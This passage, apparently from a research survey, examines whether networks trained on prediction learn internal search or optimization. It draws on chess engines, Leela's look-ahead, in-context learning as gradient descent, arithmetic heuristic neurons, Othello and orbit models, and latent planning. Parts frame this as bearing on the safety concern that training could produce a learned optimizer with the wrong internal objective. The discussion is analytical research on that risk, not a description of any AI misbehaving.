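| System | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's judgements | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
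| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | not tested | 66.5% |

The transformer reached a fast-chess rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But it was still 412 rating points below Stockfish, which means it would score on average only about 9 per cent of the points in a match between them.

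The network also had help from a program that compared the legal moves, which was in effect a hand-written search one move deep. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network rated many moves almost equally and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. In games on Lichess, the researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five seemed almost certain to win.

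Later work narrowed the gap between networks that play without search and systems that use it. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), a training loss that gives partial credit for nearby values brought the transformer level with AlphaZero's 400-simulation search on the puzzles. The table already includes this improvement. The Leela developers' *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks outperform their own at similar sizes with less computation.

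These results show that a network can predict much of a search's output without running that search. They don't show whether the network searches in some other way, because Ruoss and colleagues did not examine its internals. In tests with a smaller model, they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 40.5 per cent with four layers, 79.5 per cent with eight and 81.3 per cent with 16, but 32 layers did no better. Extra layers could help a network look further ahead, but they could also help it build better heuristics.

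In another comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, small models trained to predict the value of every legal move solved 83.3 per cent of puzzles, while those trained to predict only Stockfish's chosen move solved 65.7 per cent. The researchers attribute much of this difference to the number of training examples, since each position has one best move but many legal ones. Web text is usually closer to the chosen-move data, because it records what people did more often than how good each alternative would have been.

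### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the internals of Leela's move-choosing network. Leela's developers trained the network to predict how often a tree search would explore each move, so it too predicts a search's output. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

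Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position that affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's, then copied activations from the changed position into the strong network's run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the one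 where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Removing that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the best third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose its current one. It is weaker evidence of search, because the experiments followed one correct line of play and did not show the network comparing it with others. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and do not claim that the network uses it in every position.

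Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They decoded a move from the activations after each layer and found many puzzles where a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Among puzzles chosen by criteria otherwise similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

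The look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual on the forgotten puzzles, but the later layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. However, 87.3 per cent of them involved a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive would probably have helped even without look-ahead. The patching and probing results are therefore stronger evidence of look-ahead than this improvement is.

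Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network and came closer to testing whether it compares options. They broke its computation into thousands of simpler components, many with a recognizable chess meaning, and identified the 100 that most affected each of its two leading moves. The two sets shared only about 13 components on average, so the network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel. But this might reflect the network's design, because it calculates each move's final score from the move's starting and ending squares.

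In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. Removing a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability to 91.7 per cent. Even a search one move deep would have found the checkmate with the white pawn in place. Lin and colleagues traced the error to components that gave too much weight to defence.

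So heuristics override a winning move even in networks trained to predict a search's output. Chess should favour learned search more than web text does, because every training target came from a search and the network had no written reasoning to draw on. People often act out of habit, and when they plan, they often describe the plan before carrying it out. A language model can therefore learn to predict much of human behaviour before it needs to repeat anyone's search.

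## Whether in-context learning is a form of learned optimization

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a prompt in which sentences about bad meals end in the label "bar" and sentences about pleasant evenings end in "foo". After a dozen examples, a language model labels new sentences correctly, although nothing in its pretraining gave "foo" that meaning. Its weights don't change, so the learning must happen while it runs. If the model does this by running an optimization algorithm on the examples, then training on text prediction alone has produced a form of learned optimization.

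### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Suppose each number in a sequence is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. A learner can fit a multiplier Φ to the two pairs it has seen, 1→2 and 2→4, by minimizing the squared error

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ·1)² + ½(4 − Φ·2)²

At Φ = 0, the slope of L is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. One step of gradient descent with a step size η of 0.2 moves Φ to 2, so the learner predicts that 4 will be followed by 8. With a step size of 0.1, Φ would reach only 1 and the learner would predict 4.

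An attention layer can make the same prediction without ever computing Φ. Attention compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, then adds up the *values* at those positions, weighted by how well the keys match the query. Let the query be the current number, 4, and let each pair supply its first number as the key and its second as the value. The matches are 4·1 = 4 and 4·2 = 8, and the weighted sum of the values is 4·2 + 8·4 = 40. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 8 again. The two calculations agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order:

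(η Σ value · key) · query = η Σ value · (key · query)

The left side fits a multiplier and applies it, and the right side is attention. The same identity holds when the elements are lists of numbers and Φ is a matrix. It is exact only for *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax function that standard transformers use to turn matches into positive weights adding up to 1. If the learner starts from a guess Φ₀ instead of zero, each value must be the error that Φ₀ makes on that pair. Each position must also hold both its own element and the one before it, or there are no pairs to learn from.

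Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) described this construction in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* and tested whether transformers learn it during training. They trained transformers to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. Each sequence followed a new random rule, so a model had to infer the rule from the sequence itself and could not rely on rules memorized from earlier ones.

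A single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly the weights in the construction, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. The first layer of standard softmax transformers learned to combine each element with the previous one, which supplies the pairs used in the construction. Models with three and seven layers predicted about as well as three and seven steps of a more elaborate algorithm, which rescales the problem so that a gradient step gets closer to the best fit. Probes predicted the next element more accurately from each successive layer.

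The evidence is strongest for the single layer, where the algorithm is visible in the weights. For the full transformers, the evidence is mostly matching error curves and successful probes, which a different algorithm of similar accuracy might also produce. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their transformers as a concrete toy model of the mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, and say that more work is needed outside controlled settings.

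Even the single layer is a borderline case under the definition of an optimizer used here. It moves toward a better predictor, but it doesn't try several predictors and compare their errors. Deeper models fit the definition better if their layers really do improve a provisional answer step by step.

### When training reaches the gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training can arrive at this solution, under conditions that are easy to state but fairly restrictive:

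- The model is one layer of linear attention, and training uses infinitely small steps.
- The weights start in a simple diagonal pattern that already resembles the solution.
- The rule for each sequence acts on every coordinate separately and leaves its size unchanged.
- Certain averages over the coordinates of the first element are zero, as they are when the coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero.

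Under these conditions, the trained layer performs one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, but it may still predict badly. If the first elements come from a normal distribution, its predictions average one fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence is. The layer uses the same step size for all sequences, and squared error gives the most weight to sequences of large numbers, which need a short step, so the trained step is much too short for typical sequences. The layer runs an optimization algorithm and gets a poor result, which is the reverse of Hubinger's bottle cap.

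The layer does recover the rule for some special distributions, such as when every first element has one nonzero coordinate, always of the same size. When the first element is instead always a list of ones, Zheng and colleagues proved that training generally does not lead to plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it leads to a variant that rescales the step. Starting from random weights gave similar results in the simulations, so the diagonal start required by the proof may matter less in practice.

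### Whether pretrained models do the same

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that work of this kind shows that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, but does not show that pretraining on natural text produces such weights. The earlier studies they criticize trained transformers only on examples of regression problems, then tested them on similar problems. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues described above partly answer this objection because they used next-token prediction, but their sequences were still much closer to regression than to English.

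The weights of real models also differ from those in the construction. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the construction needs more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some matrices to be zero. Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries than that.

They then gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text classification task, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning by gradient descent, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. Prompting and fine-tuning agreed less with each other than did two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The order of examples is also a problem for the gradient descent account, because it strongly affects the model's answers but has no effect on a gradient step taken on the whole batch.

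These comparisons don't rule out gradient descent on a smaller predictor. The supposed predictor exists in the activations, and fine-tuning the whole model, or one matrix in one layer, may imitate it poorly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network. Gradient descent can also depend on the order of examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, explains that when each position sees only earlier ones, the construction it describes processes examples one after another and may never settle on the best fit. But Shen and colleagues found that prompting was more sensitive to order than two common methods that update on examples in sequence, so this is only a partial reply.

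### Recognizing tasks and combining them

The main alternative to the optimization account is recognition, in which the model uses the examples to identify which of its stored tasks to perform. Wies and colleagues proved that recognition is enough for in-context learning in their setting. In Hahn and Goyal's theory, the model can combine stored parts into tasks it has never seen. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) used LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion weights to test these two accounts against a third, in which the model runs a general learning algorithm.

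The researchers first replaced the labels in classification tasks with arbitrary tokens. Pretraining is very unlikely to have included these tasks, yet the largest model scored above 80 per cent once it had enough examples. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't only recognizing tasks from pretraining. They then kept the original labels but replaced the words of the texts using a consistent substitution. The same model scored about 41 per cent, no better than chance, while a simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored around 50. They argue that a general learning algorithm should have handled both changes.

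That conclusion is too broad, because the result is good evidence only against a learner that starts from raw tokens. A learner could instead fit a predictor to the meanings of sentences, which pretraining has taught the model to extract, and the substitution destroys those meanings. Von Oswald and colleagues found something similar in their harder sequences, where early layers computed useful features for later layers to fit.

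In a simpler test, whose results are harder to explain away, Li and colleagues asked the model to learn random pairings between category names and other tokens. Every test item appeared among the examples, and linear regression by gradient descent learned the pairings almost perfectly. The model averaged only 60 per cent on the dataset with the most categories, but 96 per cent when the pairings were synonyms. It was also better at classification with arbitrary labels when it could learn the label pairing on its own. These results favour the view that in-context learning combines familiar tasks, at least in LLaMA2, the only model family they tested.

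### Weight updates that never happen

A newer account describes in-context learning as an implicit change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer with weights *W*. Let *a* be the output of the attention layer without the examples, and *a*′ its output with them. The network would give the same answer without the examples if *W* changed by

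Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

With single numbers, if *W* = 3, *a* = 2 and *a*′ = 4, then Δ*W* is 3, because the changed weight gives (3 + 3)·2 = 12, the same as 3·4. Δ*W* changes with each token added to the prompt, and Dherin and colleagues show that the sequence of changes has the form of gradient descent.

This is a mathematical equivalence, and the network never computes Δ*W*. The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't be evidence that training produced an optimizer. Dherin and colleagues also point out that any series of additive updates can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. They do show that particular weights make the implicit update a real gradient step on the squared error, but the question is then whether pretraining finds such weights.

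### Tests inside pretrained models

The most direct evidence comes from two 2026 studies that intervened on the activations of pretrained models. Gao and Gao traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights handle prompts like the one with "foo" and "bar". In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads copy the class of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, into the activations at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence's and copy them. Other heads counteract a tendency to repeat the latest label.

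In one test, replacing the sentence in a single example with one of the opposite class lowered the log odds of the correct answer by 2.87. Patching in only the changed keys at the labels, in the layers that do the matching, lowered them by 2.35. Using a different sentence of the same class as the replacement made almost no difference.

Gao and Gao call this an associative lookup, and the circuit they describe has no stage that measures how badly a provisional rule fits the examples and then revises the rule. But the lookup has nearly the same form as the attention side of the identity above, with sentence classes as keys and labels as values. A single gradient step from zero is also a lookup, one that weights the matches in a particular way. Calling the lookup optimization adds little unless the model takes further steps that correct the errors left by the first. The study covers only two-class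 labelling with up to twelve examples, in models much smaller than today's leading ones.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose a task with more scope for iterative methods. Each symbol in their sequences depends on a hidden state that changes at random, as a person's clothes give imperfect clues to the weather. Twelve pretrained models approached the best possible predictions as the sequences grew longer. No single algorithm matched the models in all 75 versions of the task, but the researchers did rule out the standard method of repeatedly re-estimating the hidden process, the clearest case of iterative optimization among the candidates.

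Dai and colleagues probed and patched Qwen-3-1.7B. The method that best matched the model predicts from the last few symbols, using weights fitted to the sequence so far. They conclude that language models learn approximations resembling gradient descent over a short window, even where a longer memory would predict better. However, the patches tested this method's predictions, while the evidence for its fitted weights came from a probe. The model could be fitting those weights by gradient descent or by something closer to counting which symbols follow which.

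### Whether web text has enough tasks

In synthetic settings, models move from memorizing tasks to using a general method once they are trained on enough tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that this change happened between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for eight-dimensional regression problems.

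Web text surely contains more tasks than that by most ways of counting, but the threshold doesn't apply to language models. The regression tasks all had the same form and the same best method. The threshold also rose when the model had more or wider layers, presumably because it could store more tasks, and language models are far larger than the models in this experiment.

Web text probably meets the condition for looking things up in the context. Documents constantly introduce their own names, abbreviations and formats, far too many for a model to store, but a model can handle them all by finding the earlier case that matches and reusing what followed it. Passages where fitting a numerical rule to a list of examples helps prediction are much rarer. This would explain why Gao and Gao found a lookup, although nobody has shown that the composition of web text is the cause.

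### Fitting a predictor and choosing an action

Suppose a prompt lists ten restaurants with one diner's ratings, then describes an eleventh. A model could fit a rule to the ten ratings and use it to predict the next. This would be optimization over rules, with each rule scored by how well it fits the ratings already in the prompt. Deciding where the diner should eat is different because the model would have to predict a rating for each restaurant and recommend the one with the highest, choosing its output for the expected consequences.

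The safety argument concerns the second operation, as when the maze agent looks for a way around a wall. A model that fits a predictor also has an internal objective, and training can produce the wrong one. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their sequence models, when given lists of questions and answers, also treated each answer and the next question as a pair to learn from, which made their predictions worse. But nothing in the fitting procedure would lead the model to influence its later inputs to improve the fit.

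Fitting could still make the more worrying kind of search easier to learn in later training, because a model that can learn from its context what actions lead to already has one of the parts that search needs.

The diversity argument works well for fitting in the synthetic experiments, where every sequence needs a different answer, one method finds them all, and a few layers can carry it out. Gradient descent can also learn this method gradually, because even a rough fit lowers the loss, whereas a partly correct trace through a star graph does not. For pretrained language models, the argument explains why they have general ways of using their context. It gives much less reason to expect those ways to involve search, because a lookup also covers an unlimited number of tasks and takes less computation.

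The argument that task diversity favors learned optimization applies very weakly to choosing actions. A model in pretraining cannot affect the text it predicts, no matter how many tasks it is trained on. More tasks therefore create more occasions to fit a rule, but little pressure to compare actions by their consequences.

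## Evidence that language models rely on narrow heuristics

Researchers who look inside networks trained on prediction have often found that they use large numbers of simple rules where one short procedure would work. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic, board games and physics, where the short procedure is well known and easy to compare with what the network does.

### How language models add and subtract

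In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models represent each number, up to some limit, as a single token, so they must produce the whole answer in one forward pass. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Layers in the second half of the network then build up the answer there.

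Each of these layers contains thousands of *neurons*, units that respond to some pattern in the input and change the scores of certain output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right. For each operation, the researchers compared the 3,200 most important neurons with a list of simple patterns, and 91 per cent matched at least one. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a fixed number.

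Rules like these can combine to give the right answer even though none of them is enough to find it alone. Suppose the prompt is "18 + 4 =" and three rules apply. The first favours numbers from 15 to 30, because 18 and 4 are about the right size to add up to one of them. The second favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. It uses only the remainders of 18 and 4, which are 3 and 4. These add up to 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. The third favours even numbers, because 18 and 4 are both even. If each rule gives one point to every number that fits it, only 22 gets three points.

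| Candidate | From 15 to 30 | Remainder of 2 after dividing by 5 | Even | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In a real model many more neurons contribute, with different strengths. Nikankin and colleagues tested their account by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, though, the matching neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less in total.

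The researchers wrote the list of patterns themselves, so it favours patterns that people easily recognize. They also warned that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a newer model, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. People add from right to left, but the model writes the sum from left to right, so it must determine each carry before it has written the digits further right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry into the hundreds is the whole part of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which is 1. The model's activations vary smoothly with the unrounded value, 1.51 in this example, and its errors are most common when that value is close to a whole number, where a slightly wrong estimate changes the carry. This way of finding carries differs from both the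 school method and a list of unrelated patterns.

Some of the rules are also parts of a shared procedure. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in one layer help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

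These neurons form groups that track the sum in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like the remainders in the table. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just those two, probability moved to neighbouring numbers that were odd when the sum was even, or even when it was odd. Removing the "even" column from the table has a similar effect, since it leaves 17, 22 and 27 tied.

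The form of an arithmetic problem affects a model's accuracy more than it affects which neurons the model uses. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same 2,520 multiplications in different forms. The model solved 97 per cent of them as Python code, 75 per cent as plain symbols and 65 per cent as word problems, yet many of the same neurons were important in all three forms. Copying these neurons' activations from a successful run into a failed run on the same numbers corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. Because the copied activations came from a run that had already found the answer, this result shows that the neurons carry the answer in every form, but it does not explain why the failed run went wrong.

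It is unclear how far these findings apply to other models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) report that features that repeat in regular cycles account for 84 per cent of the effect on answers in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23 per cent in the newer Gemma4-12B. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies support heuristics and others more structured algorithms, and that the field has no unified account. All of these models are also much smaller than today's leading ones.

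### Local rules in an Othello network

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, then flips the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the small Othello network whose activations encode the board predicts legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time.

Researchers who reverse-engineered this network in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each tied to a few squares. For example, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. This rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, and it is sometimes wrong, because the disc on B4 or C4 may not be the opponent's. Later layers correct the mistake. The researchers also found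 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal.

They presented these as interim results and could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. They also pointed out that the network seems much larger than the game requires, so it has room for many rules. A smaller network might have to learn a more general solution.

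Later work partly challenges the view that the network is a miscellaneous collection of heuristics. It compared neurons with a regular family of rules, each covering one square, one direction and one number of discs to flip. A full set of these rules would be the real rule of the game, written out for each place it applies. However, the network is not exact, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58.

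### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those orbits with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

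The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law makes this proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A separate program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

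Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks. The important evidence is that no single law fitted all five samples. The odd formulas mean little, because a formula-finding program will return a formula however messy the predictions are.

But the original task did little to make the network learn about force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows a simple repeating path that can be predicted from its earlier positions. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained very little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula.

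The same researchers took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have kept only the information about the board that their training task required.

### How much simple statistics can predict

These cases are all artificial or very specialized. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines ordinary text. It measures how closely the probabilities that language models give to words match three simple statistics: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of its context. The study covers more than 1,400 copies of models, saved at different points in training, with between 14 million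 and 12 billion weights. Together, the three statistics explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions.

All the models, which included transformers and two other kinds of network, went through similar phases. Early in training, their predictions resembled the overall frequencies of words, then the frequencies of word pairs, and later those of sequences of up to five words.

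However, a close match with simple statistics doesn't show that a model uses them. After "the United States of", any competent method will predict "America". The test also used words in single sentences, where the next word can rarely depend on a long plot or argument. The variation that the statistics leave unexplained may include the few words that search would help to predict. The result is better evidence about the text than about the models, since it mainly shows that a much more sophisticated method has little to gain over these statistics on most words.

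### Inconsistent answers from newer models

Newer models still make mistakes that seem to come from narrow rules. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 46 language models and 142 people on everyday cause and effect. One question asked whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1 per cent did when the question was about stew. The models tended to make the same kinds of mistake as people.

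People averaged 71 per cent on the main test, and Gemma-4-12b, whose pattern of answers was closest to theirs, averaged 61 per cent. GPT-5.2 reached 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent. In Gemma, the researchers identified some attention heads that respond mainly to the relation that matters, such as "north of", and others that respond mainly to incidental content, such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less like people's, but switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

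This is better evidence of a mechanism than the mistakes are because, as Studdiford and Lupyan point out, a system can have abstract knowledge and express it only some of the time. They could not examine the internals of the best-performing models, so it is unclear whether those models have more general methods or just better patterns.

The same caution applies to the most recent evidence of unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, each built from a question that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be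 right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Brittle rules would produce such a gap, but so would occasional random slips. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each of four independent tries will succeed on all four only 89 per cent of the time, so random slips alone could account for most of the drop. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. A model may count by a general method and still get the wrong total because it misjudges which mugs are steaming.

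### Whether heuristics and algorithms exclude each other

Many local rules may be the best way for a network of fixed depth to do some calculations. A person follows a game of Othello by updating the board after every move, each time starting from the previous board. A transformer that reads a list of moves cannot do this in the same way. If it finishes computing the board for move 20 in its fifth layer, only the sixth layer and above can use that board at move 21, so the first five layers cannot use it to compute the next one.

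The network has to reconstruct each board from the list of moves within a few layers. Applying rules that are usually right and then correcting the errors is a reasonable way to do that. A general rule for flipping discs might not save much computation, since the network would still have to apply it at every square and in every direction within those layers.

The arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues found each follow a simple rule, but together they carry out a procedure that works for numbers, months and hours. Whether to call this a set of heuristics or an algorithm depends partly on whether one is describing the individual neurons or the procedure as a whole.

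Search normally uses heuristics, as in the best chess programs. A network could use some heuristics to suggest options and others to score them, so finding heuristics in its neurons doesn't rule out search. To rule it out, researchers would have to show that the network never compares the options.

Every language model scores all the tokens in its vocabulary at the end of a forward pass, whatever it has learned. Scoring candidate answers and picking the highest, as in the addition table, is therefore not enough to make a model an optimizer. A search for the answer to 18 + 4 would need something more, such as trying 22 and checking whether subtracting 4 gives 18. Nikankin and colleagues found nothing of this kind.

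### Why heuristics persist despite diverse data

The simplest explanation is that most of these tasks did not require search. Addition, legal moves in Othello and the force on a planet can all be calculated directly, so even a network that had learned to do so perfectly would not be comparing options. The studies are therefore weak evidence against the claim that diverse tasks favour search. They are more relevant to the separate argument that training favours compact solutions, since a strong bias of that kind should have produced one compact routine for addition instead of thousands of neurons with overlapping rules. The evidence on that argument is mixed, however, because Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for several kinds of addition.

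Another explanation is that predicting web text takes fewer distinct policies than the text's variety suggests. The arithmetic studies support this directly, because the models use many of the same neurons for sums in symbols, code and words, and for questions about months and hours, even though these look like different tasks. The success of simple word statistics suggests that much of ordinary prediction also takes few distinct policies.

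This explanation works less well for everyday reasoning. What happens when someone pushes a wagon, drops a glass or turns on a stove depends on facts about wagons, glasses and stoves, so the number of policies needed may be very large. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that pattern matching suits such problems because ignoring the particulars rarely helps. In terms of the toy model, N is large, but search becomes harder to build as N grows.

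The Othello network probably learned some of its rules because a forward pass is short. Vafa and colleagues also trained several kinds of network on sequences of left and right steps along a line of five positions. They then fine-tuned each network on new tasks and tested whether it treated sequences alike when they ended in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at every step, scored 0.78. The designs differ in other ways too, so depth may not fully explain the gap. Limited depth is a poor explanation for the rules in short additions, because any method of doing them fits easily into a forward pass.

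If models make errors because they lack computation, letting them reason for longer should help. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, so a lack of computation seems to explain some errors but not most of those that remain.

Finally, search may be useful but hard for gradient descent to reach. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training and found that its arithmetic rules accumulated gradually. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method. This pattern would appear if search were hard to reach, but also if rules were simply the best solution available.

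The graph experiments of Saparov and colleagues separate these possibilities better because they varied how many examples required search while keeping the total number fixed. A similar experiment with language would keep the amount of text fixed and increase the share of passages that can be predicted only through search, starting with easy ones. If search then appeared, it was probably absent before because it too rarely helps predict ordinary text. If models still relied on heuristics, the limits of gradient descent or of a single forward pass would be the better explanation.

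## Planning ahead within the activations of language models

A network that relies mostly on heuristics could still plan in some cases, since next-token prediction on ordinary English rewards looking at least one word ahead. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Claude's developer, Anthropic, gave an example in the discussion of the company's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. When someone asks what to call a person who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", it has to take into account that the following word will begin with a vowel.

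Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this *latent planning* because the plan exists only in the model's activations. First, the model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea, and this representation must cause the model to produce that word or idea (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). In Olah's example, a representation of "astronomer" would have to cause the model to write both "An" and "astronomer".

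Some representations meet only the first condition. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't help produce "is".

### Why reading a future word is not enough

Earlier research often used a weaker test. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning a paragraph if information about that paragraph can be decoded from the model's activations before the model starts writing it. They copied the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a paragraph break into a second copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt. They then compared what the second copy wrote with the original next paragraph.

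The similarity was 0.43, compared with 0.20 for a copy that received no information and 0.82 for a fresh attempt given the whole preceding text. A trained linear map from the activations to a summary of the paragraph reached 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the activations contain rough information about what comes next.

However, a probe can predict later tokens even when the model has not planned them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the number five steps ahead, although the model only has to add two at each step.

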